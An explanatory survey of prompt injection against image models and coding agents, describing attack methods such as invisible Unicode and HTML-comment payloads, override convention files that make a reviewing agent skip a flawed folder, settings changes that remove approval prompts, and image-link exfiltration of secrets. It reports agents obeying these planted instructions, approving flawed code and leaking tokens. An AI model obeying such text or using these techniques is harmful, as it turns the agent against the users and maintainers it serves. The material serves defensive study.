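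Computed changes might still help an attacker when combined with written text. According to SecurityWeek, a second study by the Cisco team found that pixel-level changes can make a model follow written instructions too degraded for a person to read. Because the words carry the instruction, the computed pattern only has to make them legible to the model, a more modest goal than controlling the entire output.

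For now, purely computed images mainly threaten products that run open models, because an attacker can download the same weights and test an image on them as often as needed. A company that chooses an open model to keep its data in-house therefore has to consider an attack that users of closed models can largely discount.

### Pictures that convey a request without words

An image can carry an instruction in ordinary pictures, without letters or hidden patterns. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes rebuses, or picture puzzles, that the company's security team calls semantic prompt injections. A printer, a waving person and a globe stand for "print hello world", and a model that received these pictures wrote a program to do so. A sleeping person, a dot and a stopwatch produced code for a timer.

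The Unix command that displays a file's contents is called `cat`. In one example, a picture of a cat followed by a picture of a document led a model to read a file, which is the first step towards leaking its contents. The model deleted a file in another example, after a picture of a dustbin followed by one of a document.

People can see a payload made of pictures but have no reason to read it as an instruction, and a scanner that looks for text will find none. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or any knowledge of the resizing software, only a good guess at how the model will interpret the pictures. NVIDIA attributes the effect to models that process visual and text tokens together from the first layer, such as Meta's Llama 4, and to training that rewards models for solving visual puzzles. In the demonstrations, the model's visible reasoning referred to deciphering an image puzzle.

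NVIDIA published videos of successful cases but no success rates, and it describes no trial in which the puzzle competed with an unrelated request from a user. Chen and colleagues found that such competition was a serious obstacle even for plainly written commands. A rebus also conveys exact details poorly. The attacker who wants the shop's configuration values would have to indicate the right file and where the values should go, and it is hard to draw a file path or an email address.

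Interface designs are especially difficult because they are full of icons that stand for actions. A dustbin next to a document in the developer's mock-up would normally mean that the page needs a delete button. The agent has to recognise the dustbin as something to draw on the page, not as an instruction to delete her files. In most cases it presumably will, and the attacker has no good way to make the mistake more likely without adding words.

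## Reference images given to image generators

The attacks described so far target models that produce text, such as the agent that builds the sign-in page. Image generators also take reference images. Suppose the developer wants a banner for the page and gives an image generator some product photographs from the same freelance designer. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images in one request, according to Willison. The possible effects of a payload in one of these images depend on which part of the generator processes the image.

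### Steering a picture and following an instruction

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. During training, software mixes a clean picture $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so that later steps contain more noise. The network learns to estimate the noise, and at generation time the software removes the estimate step by step. To match a request, the network also receives vectors that describe the prompt, $f_p$, and the reference image, $f_x$. Its estimate is then $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, f_p, f_x)$.

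In an older design, those vectors come from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its description similar vectors. DALL-E 2 works this way, as does IP-Adapter, an add-on for open diffusion models. The reference image can only pull the result towards its own features, because no part of this design reads a sentence and carries it out.

CLIP also extracts features from printed words, so it represents a photograph with the word "hat" on it somewhat like a photograph of a hat. *Not Just Text* (2024) showed that words added to an input image change what CLIP-guided models draw. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025), Cheng, Xiao and colleagues printed whole instructions on portraits, such as to give the person a hat, while the typed prompt asked for an unrelated change of style or pose. They scored how closely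 the output matched the attacker's word. For a hat, the score of a DALL-E 2-style model rose from a baseline of 16.8 to 23.6. Adding an instruction to the typed prompt to ignore text in the image did not lower the score, which was 23.8.

A resemblance score cannot show whether the model followed the instruction or only responded to the word "hat" in it. For a model steered by CLIP, the second explanation is enough to account for the result. It would also explain why the order to ignore the text failed, since that order only adds more features to those already steering the model.

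In the second design, a language model reads the request, and often the reference image, and writes the prompt for the image generator. *Nano Banana "Base model mode"* (Weiss, 2026) describes Nano Banana Pro as working this way. Google's Gemini 3 Pro changes the user's prompt before the image model receives it, unless the user gets it to leave the prompt unchanged. If the language model can read images, it can follow an instruction in a reference image, as the vision-language models in the previous section did. It can also put any information it has into the prompt.

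Many recent generators fall between the two designs. Qwen-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit, two open image editors, use a vision-language model to turn the request and the picture into vectors for the image generator, without first writing a new prompt. Woolf (2025) describes the original Nano Banana as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

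Image generators can act on instructions drawn in a picture. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that several image editors, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5, carried out requests drawn in the image when the text field was empty. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) measures the same ability with harmless instructions from the user, such as boxes marking where objects should go and arrows showing the direction of wind or light. Across 1,241 tasks, Nano Banana Pro had the highest average score for following the visual instructions, 5.67 out of 10, while the four open models scored between 2.3 and 2.5. The leading products therefore have the ability an attacker needs, but it is unreliable even when the user wants the instructions followed.

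### A faint logo that reappears during editing

A reference image can also change the output without containing any instruction. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) hid logos in pictures by shifting the red, green and blue values inside the logo's outline by 2 steps out of 255. By a standard measure of human perception, shifts of 1 or 2 were invisible for every logo they tried, and shifts of 4 or more were consistently visible. When a user later asked an image editor to add a car to such a picture, the car often had a Mercedes-Benz logo.

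The attack works best on plain backgrounds. The editor rarely drew the logo in pictures with highly varied colours. The request also has to suit the logo. A hidden Mercedes-Benz logo reappeared in 45% of edits that added a car but only 4% of edits that added a bag.

Sun and colleagues tested two ways of getting the logo into the picture. In the phishing-based attack, the attacker runs a cheap or free image-generation site. The site adds a request for an uncluttered composition to the user's prompt, generates the picture with the open diffusion model FLUX.1-dev, and inserts the logo. The user then takes the picture to a trusted editor. The researchers tried six logos, four from real companies and two of their own design, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. The logo appeared in 52.3% of pictures edited with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% of those edited with GPT Image 1.5. The average was 44.4%,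 compared with 2.7% without a hidden logo. These figures apply only to edits that suited the logo, because the researchers selected prompts for such edits.

In the poison-based attack, the attacker publishes an altered copy of FLUX.1-dev, which the user downloads and runs locally. The researchers trained the copy first to leave large plain backgrounds and then to draw a faint logo on them. When the copy put a logo in a picture, the logo reappeared after editing in 44.2% of cases with Gemini and 43.2% with GPT. Excluding cases where a person could have noticed the logo in the first picture gives the paper's headline figure of 32.2%. These figures exclude pictures in which the altered model failed to insert a logo, so a user would encounter the effect less often.

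The developer can be exposed without using a suspicious website or model. The designer's photographs could already contain a hidden logo, and Sun and colleagues point out that people may also edit altered pictures they find online.

Their defence targets the plain background, so nobody has to specify which logo to look for. One model finds the smooth regions of the picture and a second repaints them before the picture goes to the editor. They report success rates of 87.4% against the phishing-based attack and 92.3% against the poison-based one, where success means that the edited picture has no logo. About half of the edited pictures had no logo even without the defence, so these rates make it sound more effective than it is. If the 87.4% refers to pictures edited with Gemini, the share with a logo fell from 52.3% to 12.6%, a reduction of about three quarters. Repainting also suits photographs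 better than interface mock-ups, which consist largely of smooth areas that the developer wants to keep unchanged.

This attack falls outside Liu and colleagues' definition of prompt injection, which requires an injected instruction. The attack injects none, and the editor does what the user asked. The hidden logo only settles a detail the user left open, the make of the car. The low rate for bags fits this reading, since a written order to add the logo would presumably depend less on what the user was adding. The attack still resembles prompt injection if, as Sun and colleagues suggest, the editor mistakes the logo for part of what the user wants.

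Branding injection is better classed as hidden steering than as prompt injection. The distinction makes little difference to a shop that publishes a banner with a rival's logo on it, but it matters for secrets, because a logo can't carry an instruction to find a password and copy it.

### Words meant only for a sign

Image generators can also depict the meaning of words that the user only wants written in the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, call this rendered-text semantic leakage. In one example, the prompt asks for a bus station with a large sign about a brown leather suitcase by the door. The user wants those words only on the sign, but the model also puts a suitcase in the station. "Leakage" here means that the words' meaning affects the rest of the picture, not that a secret is revealed.

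Li and colleagues chose 60 targets that the lettering might add or change, such as a dog, a red jacket, fog or a watercolour style. They worded each target as a description, a statement about the image and a command, and placed each wording in two different scenes, giving six pictures per target. Before scoring a picture $x$, their software found the lettering with OCR and blurred or covered it, leaving the rest of the scene, $R(x)$. They did this to keep the scoring model from identifying the target by reading the lettering.

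One of their measures compares the wording $y$ with the scene it came with and with two control scenes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which have the same description but neutral or made-up words on the sign:

$$\text{NSL} = \text{sim}(y, R(x)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{sim}(y, R(x_1)) + \text{sim}(y, R(x_2))\right].$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of the CLIP vectors. A positive result means that the lettering shifted the scene towards its own meaning, and the average ranged from 0.052 to 0.078 across the six models. Those numbers are hard to interpret alone, so a vision-language model was also used as a judge to score whether the target was visible in the scene, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as leakage, and no control picture reached that level. A human check of the judge's results for the open models found that about 97% of the cases counted as leakage were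 correct, and that about 18% of the real cases were missed.

| Model | Requested words that OCR could read in the picture | Average score for the target | Targets that appeared in at least one of six pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-2-dev | 56% | 0.64 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 57% | 0.54 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 74% | 0.38 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 74% | 0.38 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 92% | 0.73 | 98.3% |
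| Nano-Banana-2 | 94% | 0.67 | 98.3% |

The last column favors the attacker because it requires only one success in six, but the two commercial models were both the best at drawing the words and the most affected by them. In their clear cases of leakage, the important words were also correct on the sign 92% of the time on average, so failed lettering doesn't fully explain the effect. Some of the leakage may be what users want. Someone who asks for a poster with the words "summer sale" probably expects a summery picture, and models have presumably learned from many posters like that.

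In this experiment, plain descriptions had a stronger effect on average than commands on the open models, and all three wordings worked well on the commercial models. As with the hidden logo, the meaning of the words seems to have influenced the output more than whether they were phrased as a command.

Having a language model rewrite the prompt doesn't reliably remove the effect. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite harmful requests and then checked them with safety filters. When the harmful content was in the description of the scene, rewriting cut the share of flagged prompts from 100% to 42.7%. When it was in the lettering, the share fell only from 98.3% to 87.5%, because the rewriter can't change the words without departing from what the user asked for.

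Li and colleagues' own mitigation works inside the model, so it requires the model's weights. In FLUX-2-dev, the content of the scene takes shape before the letters become legible. They identified the parts of the prompt's vectors that carry most of the lettering's meaning, masked them for the first 20 denoising steps, and then restored them so that the model could still draw the words. On harmful lettering, this reduced leakage from 97.5% to 65.0% of cases and barely changed the share of words that OCR could read. On two sets of ordinary requests, that share fell from 98.5% to 95.0% and from 93.7% to 86.7%. They call the method preliminary and tested it only on this model.

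In all of these tests, the words came from the user's typed prompt. A user who hides a forbidden request in the lettering is jailbreaking the generator. The hidden request would be an attack on the user if someone else had written the words, for instance if the developer pasted a slogan from the designer's notes into her prompt. The tests did not cover words inside a reference image.

### Recraft and the system prompt in the picture

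Steering can spoil a picture, but a generator can reveal a secret only if it has access to one. *System prompt exposure*, published by the security company Invicti in November 2024, describes an early case. Recraft v3 then topped a public ranking of image generators, and users had noticed that it could do things diffusion models normally can't. When asked for a sheet of paper with the result of 2+2, the diffusion model Flux 1.1 Pro drew the sum as written, while Recraft added the answer. Recraft also named the capital of the United States and decoded a short piece of encoded text.

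Invicti's researcher concluded that a language model was rewriting the prompts before the diffusion model received them. When he asked for a picture of a paper with the language model's name on it, the word "Claude" appeared on the paper. He then asked for a picture of the language model's instructions, and after many tries, parts of the system prompt appeared as text in the image. He used a script to generate 25 more pictures with the same request, but many were unusable. He had GPT-4o read the usable ones and compile a list of rules, which included never returning an empty response and correcting the user's spelling.

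A list that one model reconstructs from another's garbled lettering may contain errors. But two of the pictures showed example prompts that the researcher couldn't explain. Recraft told him that these were part of its system prompt, which is the best evidence that the leak was real.

The same thing has happened with later products. In November 2025, Willison highlighted an experiment by Woolf in which Nano Banana drew a refrigerator covered in word magnets that appear to spell out part of its system prompt. Weiss has since published tool definitions extracted from the Gemini wrapper of Nano Banana Pro. In the Recraft and refrigerator cases, the user typed the request. No demonstration from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced in which a reference image itself caused such a leak. This absence is only weak evidence that the attack would fail, because much of the research on image generators concerns harmful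 pictures rather than secrets.

The attack would combine two steps that researchers have shown separately. A vision-language model would have to follow an instruction in a reference image, as several did in the previous section, and then write confidential text into the prompt for the picture, as Recraft's language model did. Text in the picture would be easier to read now than in 2024, judging by the share of words that OCR could read in pictures from GPT-Image-2 (92%) and Nano-Banana-2 (94%). Image generators would probably render a long random key less accurately than ordinary words, and a single wrong character would make the key useless.

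Such an attack could reveal only what the language-model stage has been given. A diffusion model steered by CLIP receives only a prompt and some pictures, so it can't leak anything the user didn't supply, except training images it may have memorised. A language model in front of it may also hold a system prompt, earlier messages and the user's other files. In most image products, the system prompt is the most likely thing to leak, which is embarrassing but rarely dangerous unless it contains a key. The risk is greater if the developer asks her coding agent to have the banner made, because the agent has already read the .env file to build the sign-in page and would also write the image prompt.

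## Instructions in documents, web pages and repository files

Coding agents mostly read text, such as source files, documentation, bug reports and web pages. Attackers can hide instructions in text more easily than in images because software usually stores characters separately from their appearance. The model usually receives the stored characters, including any that a person viewing the finished page can't see. How the model responds to a hidden instruction depends partly on how much authority the harness gives the file containing it.

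### Text that reaches the model but not the reader

A PDF file typically stores text as characters with a position, size and colour. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page, but a program that extracts the text may copy only the characters. White letters on a white page, or letters one point high, then reach the model like any other text. Hiding text this way fails if the harness first converts each page to an image, because the text must then be legible in that image.

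Some job applicants do what the applicant in Liu and colleagues' example does. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés.

Web pages and project documentation offer a simpler way to hide instructions. On GitHub, people write bug reports, comments and README files (a project's front page) in Markdown, a plain-text format that the site converts into a formatted page. Markdown allows HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out of the formatted page. An agent usually receives the raw Markdown, including these hidden comments. An author can also hide text with styling rules. GitHub removes these rules, but package registries, documentation sites and code editors that show the same README may apply them.

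Some characters are invisible. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary keyboard characters. The letter A has the hexadecimal number 41, and its invisible tag version has the number E0041. An attacker can write a whole English sentence in tag characters without a person seeing it. An attacker can also write a message in binary with zero-width characters, using one for 0 and another for 1.

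People rarely use invisible Unicode to address AI systems, though security researchers have written a lot about it. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories (project folders) on GitHub and found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of them. Almost all of it had an ordinary purpose, such as flag emoji or Persian spelling, and only one README used it to instruct an agent. Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs contained hidden text for AI systems, 105 used HTML comments. Comments need no special characters, and projects already use them for legitimate notes, so they don't stand out.

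Files also carry metadata, such as a document's keywords or a photograph's caption, which viewers usually show in a separate properties window. Metadata reaches the model only if the harness or a tool extracts it, so the attacker has to know or guess that this happens. File names are more likely to reach the model. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *What's in Your Agent's Context?* that Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline all put a list of the project's files into the context, so an attacker can write an instruction in the name of a file deep inside a package.

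The same paper demonstrates an attack through a commit message, the short description that a programmer attaches to a set of changes. GitHub cuts off a long first line and shows the rest only if the reader expands it. When Claude Code starts, it copies the first lines of the five latest commit messages into its system prompt. In the demonstration, a maintainer checked a stranger's code, found nothing wrong and accepted it without expanding one of the messages. The hidden part looked like a project rule about file headers. When she later asked Claude Code to correct formatting, it added the header to a source file. A second agent, Aider, was watching the folder for comments in a certain format and treated the header as a request. Aider then changed Claude Code's settings so that some shell commands no longer needed approval.

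### How a harness decides what counts as guidance

Maintainers use convention files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to tell coding agents how to work on a project, for instance how to run the tests. The harness loads these files automatically and the model is supposed to follow them, whereas a web page normally enters the context as material for the task. An attacker who gets a sentence into a convention file therefore doesn't have to make the model mistake task material for an instruction.

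Li, Cui and colleagues studied how 12 harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, build the context. A typical harness loads the system prompt, the user's request, and convention files from the project folder and the user's home folder. The files in the home folder apply to every project. The harness also adds the names and descriptions of any skills, which are instruction files for particular tasks, and facts about the computer, such as the date and the current folder. It sometimes loads more convention files that it finds as the agent works.

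For each source $S_k$, the researchers recorded three things,

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the content, $\rho_k$ is the role under which the harness presents it to the model, and $\sigma_k$ is its scope. Scope runs from the current session, through every session in the project, to everything the user does on that computer. Context privilege escalation occurs when content that an attacker controls in a source $S_j$ ends up in another source $S_k$ with

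$$\rho_k > \rho_j \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_k > \sigma_j.$$

The attacker's text then has a higher rank than before, or lasts longer, or both.

Sometimes the harness gives text from a file a higher rank without any decision by the model. If Claude Code opens a file in a downloaded folder, it also loads any CLAUDE.md from that folder. An ordinary file there would rank as tool output, but the CLAUDE.md ranks as a user message. Gemini CLI searches a project's subfolders for files called GEMINI.md. In one demonstration, a user checked the obvious folders of an unfamiliar project and ran Gemini CLI in a sandbox, which is meant to stop an agent from changing anything outside the project. An instruction in a deeply nested GEMINI.md made the agent save a note with its memory tool. The tool wrote the note to the user's home folder, outside the sandbox, and Gemini CLI would load it in every later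 project.

An attack on Cline succeeded even though the model recognised it. The user asked the agent to check a bug report and print any suspicious instructions instead of following them. The model found the injection and printed it. But Cline detects tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's output, and the attacker had written the payload in those tags, so Cline executed the printed text as commands to write two files. One was a convention file telling the agent to accept the attacker's future contributions without review, and the other changed Cline's settings so it would stop asking for approval. Training the model to recognise injections better would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the harness.

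To measure the problem more widely, Li and colleagues built a tool that lists the sources in a harness's code and checks them by planting random strings and intercepting what the harness sends to the model. The tool confirmed 282 sources across the 12 harnesses, and 65% of them entered the context with the same rank as the system prompt. The same kind of file can rank differently across products. Codex and Claude Code present a project's convention files as user messages, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenClaw and Qwen Code present them as part of the system prompt.

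The tool then paired lower sources with higher ones, which gave 1,761 possible routes for escalation. For each route, it placed an instruction in the lower source telling the agent to copy a second instruction into the higher one. It deleted the first instruction and restarted the agent with an unrelated request. With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached the model on 1,315 routes, and the agent followed it on 1,034.

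These are counts of routes, and an attacker's chance of success could be much lower. The test instruction was harmless, such as adding a greeting to the answer, and a model may be more likely to follow it than an instruction to copy a password. Some of the lower sources are hard for a stranger to reach. But the tool used a simple template, and a skilled attacker could make more of the routes work. Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions to reduce the problem since the researchers reported it.

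### When a project rule becomes an attack

Suppose the online shop's AGENTS.md tells agents to skip the folder of third-party code when they review changes. A maintainer might well write this rule because other people maintain that code. The developer running the agent may never have read the rule, but she wants the agent to follow her project's rules. This is not prompt injection, because no attacker placed the instruction.

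In an example from Li and colleagues, a stranger submits nearly the same rule to a project that uses Codex to review every pull request, which is a proposed change that anyone can submit. In AGENTS.md, the maintainer tells agents to run all the tests and never to pass data from web visitors to a command shell. The stranger's pull request adds a network feature that passes such data to a shell, in a folder of third-party code. It also adds AGENTS.override.md, which Codex loads in place of AGENTS.md, with instructions to skip that folder and run only the core tests. Codex reported no flaws and approved the change. Without the override file, it found the flaw in the same code and asked for corrections.

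The file had authority because of its name and location. The review process had to open the stranger's version of the project to inspect it, so the new rule took effect before anyone had accepted it. A filter would not catch the rule by its wording, because a maintainer could have written the same sentence for good reasons.

Who wrote a hidden text doesn't always determine whether it is an attack. Nakibly and Babo count it as one if it tries to make somebody else's agent act against that person's interests, whoever wrote it. One of their attacks is a README in which a project's lead developer, who had every right to edit the file, hid an encoded order for language models to buy a certain digital token. It counts as an attack because he had no right to spend his visitors' money.

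Developers can also give a stranger's rules authority by downloading convention files. These files take effort to write, so people get ready-made ones from public repositories and marketplaces. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this practice. The attacker adds a passage that makes the agent replace a well-known software package, such as numpy, with a similarly named one that the attacker has published. The malicious package runs when the developer runs the generated code, and can then steal data without further help from the model.

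A crude instruction can get lost among the many other rules in the file. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model analyse why each attempt failed on a stand-in agent and rewrite the passage accordingly. They report that the rewritten passages also worked on other agents and models, and that existing detectors either missed most of the malicious files or raised many false alarms.

A harmless rule can also point to another file. In Claude Code, Qwen Code, Gemini CLI and Goose, a convention file can contain an @ sign followed by a path, and the harness then loads the file at that path. That file can import others, up to five levels deep in Qwen Code. Suppose the shop's AGENTS.md imports a style guide from the documentation folder. A maintainer who checks the import line and the style guide will find nothing wrong with either. Months later, a stranger proposes a small change to the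 style guide, and a reviewer approves it with little scrutiny because it is documentation. The harness now loads the stranger's text as guidance, although AGENTS.md has not changed.

Maintainers can guard against this by reviewing every imported file as strictly as the convention file that imports it. This is harder when the rule is an ordinary sentence telling the agent to consult some file. The agent then opens the file with a tool, so the contents have the lower rank of tool output. The lower rank may offer little protection, because a higher-ranking rule has already told the agent to rely on the contents. The Ghostcommit attack also used an AGENTS.md file.

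### How common hidden instructions are

Nakibly and Babo made the first large count of hidden text for AI systems on GitHub. They collected all 95 million public issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests from June to September 2026. An archive supplied roughly 48 million more items from the preceding year, including comments. After they excluded routine markers left by software tools, about 4.9 million of the 142.7 million items contained hidden text.

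Two language models in turn narrowed these down to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI system. In 60% of those, all the hidden text came from templates that GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request, so the person who posted the item hadn't written it. The researchers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items.

| Use | Number | What the text does | Who mostly writes it |
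|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 1,519 | Passes claims, status and instructions between a project's own agents | The project's own members |
| Steering output | 374 | Sets the language, tone or format of an agent's writing | Members and regular contributors |
| Defence | 345 | Restricts, identifies or traps contributors' agents | Members and regular contributors |
| Attack | 43 | Turns somebody else's agent against that person or project | Outsiders |

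The rate more than doubled, from 7.0 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September. Coordination accounts for most of the growth, and attacks show no clear trend.

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for a side job, and eight to forge its verdict, for example to get an issue past a security check. One of the attempted thefts looks like an ordinary bug report about Gemini CLI, but a hidden comment tells the project's agent for finding duplicate reports to copy its access token to a place where a later step might reveal it. The attacker had evidently studied the project, because the comment correctly names the agent's shell tool. Nine of the attacks contain such details, and 19 target projects of large technology companies.

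The count of 43 could overstate or understate the number of real attacks. Six of them send data to services that security researchers favor for tests, and some may have been meant to be harmless. The study leaves out hidden text in code or commit messages and all visible injections, including the kind in issue titles and comments that led to the thefts in the next section.

Much of the other hidden text uses the same method for harmless purposes. One project asks automated agents to add three robot emoji to the title of a pull request so that maintainers can spot machine-written contributions. Others ask agents to name their model or to leave a section of the form for a human to fill in. Only one README has an instruction in invisible Unicode. The instruction, which reads like a prank, is for language models to praise every commit by a certain contributor and to address the author by an honorific.

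Jokes and attacks can be hard to tell apart. The owner of a small Discord game had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player requested a new command and, in a hidden comment, told the agent to make it give him a million points each time and to keep this secret during review. Only game points were at stake, but he was asking for a backdoor, and Nakibly and Babo counted it as an attack.

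For the wider web, they cite a study by Khodayari and colleagues (2026) that found 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion URLs, or about 13 per million pages. The most common purposes were disruption and content protection, which means trying to keep AI systems from using a site's material. Some pages also tried to identify bots or improve somebody's reputation.

The web rate is close to GitHub's 16 per million, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies counted different things. The web study searched for 3,963 typical phrases, while Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text whatever its wording. When they tried a similar phrase search on a month of GitHub data, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, often from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

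Classifying the purpose is also hard. Of the items that reached manual review, the second language model labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had labelled as steering output.

Attackers could also target many of the coordination messages. Agents in some projects post hidden markers to claim a task or record an approval, and anyone who can comment can type the same marker. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that record an approval or a skipped check. They did not test whether the software that reads these markers verifies who posted them, and they saw no attack that copied one.

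To estimate whether the 43 attacks would work, Nakibly and Babo replayed them on five recent models with simulated tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out eight fully or in part, but none when the researchers removed the hidden comments. Projects that run an agent on every new issue have a financial reason to choose a small model, so Luna's result may be the most relevant to them. Each model gave only one response per attack, and the researchers wrote their own system prompts instead of using the projects' real ones.

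### How the user's request changes the risk

The same poisoned project can be dangerous for one request and fairly safe for another. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed malicious scripts in 20 real projects and gave Codex, running on GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. A run counted as a successful attack if a planted secret reached a simulated attacker's server. This tests whether an agent runs poisoned code, which doesn't require it to obey a written instruction, but it is still relevant here because the agent has to decide how far to trust a stranger's file.

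They varied the task, the wording of the request and the configured rules across 1,920 runs. The task mattered most. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to install the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug.

The agent also warned users less often when running tests (8.2% of runs) than when installing projects (30.9%). It had often read the poisoned file in both cases, so the difference seems to come from how it treated the contents. When asked to install one project, it examined the installation settings, noticed a suspicious command and stopped. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read a poisoned test file, treated it as part of the test setup and ran it.

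The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% compared with the standard wording. Zhu and colleagues explain this in two conflicting ways, suggesting in one passage that the agent explores more thoroughly and finds the poisoned files, and saying in another that it does less work and never reaches them. The second explanation fits their data better. In the case they examined closely, the agent made 37 tool calls after the short request and 52 after the standard one, and short requests did not lead to more warnings. Vague requests are therefore a poor safety measure, since they apparently work by making the agent do less of the job.

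When requests contained typing errors, attacks seemed to succeed slightly more often and warnings seemed rarer, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had also picked the three alternative styles because they stood out in an earlier trial on part of the same benchmark, so the results may exaggerate how much wording matters in general.

Configured security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code, led the agent to warn users more often but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. The researchers say the warning often came after the script had already run. In these tests, the agent could run anything without asking. With an approval step, a warning might come in time for the user to act.

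*CodeIPI* tests written instructions more directly. It is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests associated with the UK AI Security Institute. In each of CodeIPI's 45 samples, an agent has to fix a bug. In 35 of them, a bug report, a code comment, a README or a settings file contains an injection. The other ten are clean and are used to check whether the agent refuses harmless work. The test environment contains canaries, which are fake secrets with recognisable values, in a file and in environment variables. If a canary appears in the agent's output, the agent has leaked it. The environment has no network connection, so nothing can get out.

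The results date from April 2026:

| Model | Version from | Injections followed, of 35 | Bugs fixed, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 5 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 11 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 4 | 45 |

No model refused a clean task. The newer model from each company followed fewer injections than its predecessor, but with 35 samples, a difference of three or four could easily be chance. GPT-4o mini's score also looks better than it should, because a model that fixes fewer than half the bugs may be unable to carry out some of the injections.

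Sonnet 4 followed six of the ten injections in code comments and five of the ten in bug reports, but none in READMEs or settings files. Inspect Evals suggests that an agent has to read comments and bug reports closely to do its job, which makes instructions there harder to ignore. The pattern is much weaker in the newer models. The models also rarely reported the injections they resisted. Sonnet 4.6 pointed out one and the other models none, so a user would usually not learn that somebody had tried to attack the project.

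All five models are now out of date, and the agents had a system prompt warning them about injections, which a real project may lack. The figures may also understate leaks. Fifteen of the 35 injections were attempts to extract secrets, and the scoring software did not look for canaries in the results of tool calls, so it could have missed a secret that appeared only there. Inspect Evals corrected the software five days after publishing the figures.

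## How secrets leave in generated output

Even after the agent in the example has read both the database password and the payload, the attacker gets the password only if the agent puts it somewhere the attacker can read.

### Three conditions for a theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a model with tools: the model has access to private data, it processes untrusted text or images, and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data to the attacker. The sign-in page can meet all three, since the .env file is private data, the mock-up is untrusted content, and the code the agent writes could carry the data out.

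Without untrusted content, the agent might still copy a password into the code by mistake, but no attacker would have told it which password to copy or where to put it. Untrusted content is hard to keep out, however. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* includes an example from August 2025. Support software can automatically turn a customer's email into a ticket for developers, and the security firm Zenity Labs put malicious instructions in such a ticket. When a developer asked the coding agent Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent sometimes found an access token in the project and sent it to the attacker's website. Because models often refuse requests to steal keys, Zenity Labs called the token a rotten apple and gave the letters it began with. Cursor advised its users to connect the agent only to trusted sources, which Willison considers very difficult because attackers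 have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

An agent without the private data may still follow the footer's instruction but find only made-up values, or the password of a test database, to write into the comment, so the attacker gains little. The attacker could still do other harm, as with the hidden login in DeepKeep's example, which needed no secret.

Even if the agent can't send data outside, it may copy the real password into a comment in a private repository, where no outsider can read it at first. If the comment is in the page's HTML or JavaScript, every visitor's browser will receive it once the shop publishes the page, unless the shop's build software strips comments. The maintainers might also expose the password later by making the repository public or inviting the designer in to adjust the layout. TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025* reports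 GitGuardian's finding that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets written into the code.

Even when all three conditions hold, the model may ignore the payload, and then nothing is stolen. Willison argues that developers shouldn't rely on this. He considers a defence that stops 99% of attacks a failure, because an attacker will look for the 1% that get through. He recommends removing one condition altogether and thinks the route by which data leaves is generally the easiest to remove. Several companies have tried to close that route but left gaps.

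### Links and images with the secret in their address

A web address can contain data, which is how a browser sends a search term to a search engine. Markdown can display an image from a given address. Suppose a payload gets the model to write an image whose address is on the attacker's server and ends with a password. The chat window or code editor requests the image to display it, and the attacker's server records the address, including the password. The model needs no network access because the user's software sends the request. An ordinary link can leak a secret in the same way, but only if someone clicks on it or the application fetches a preview.

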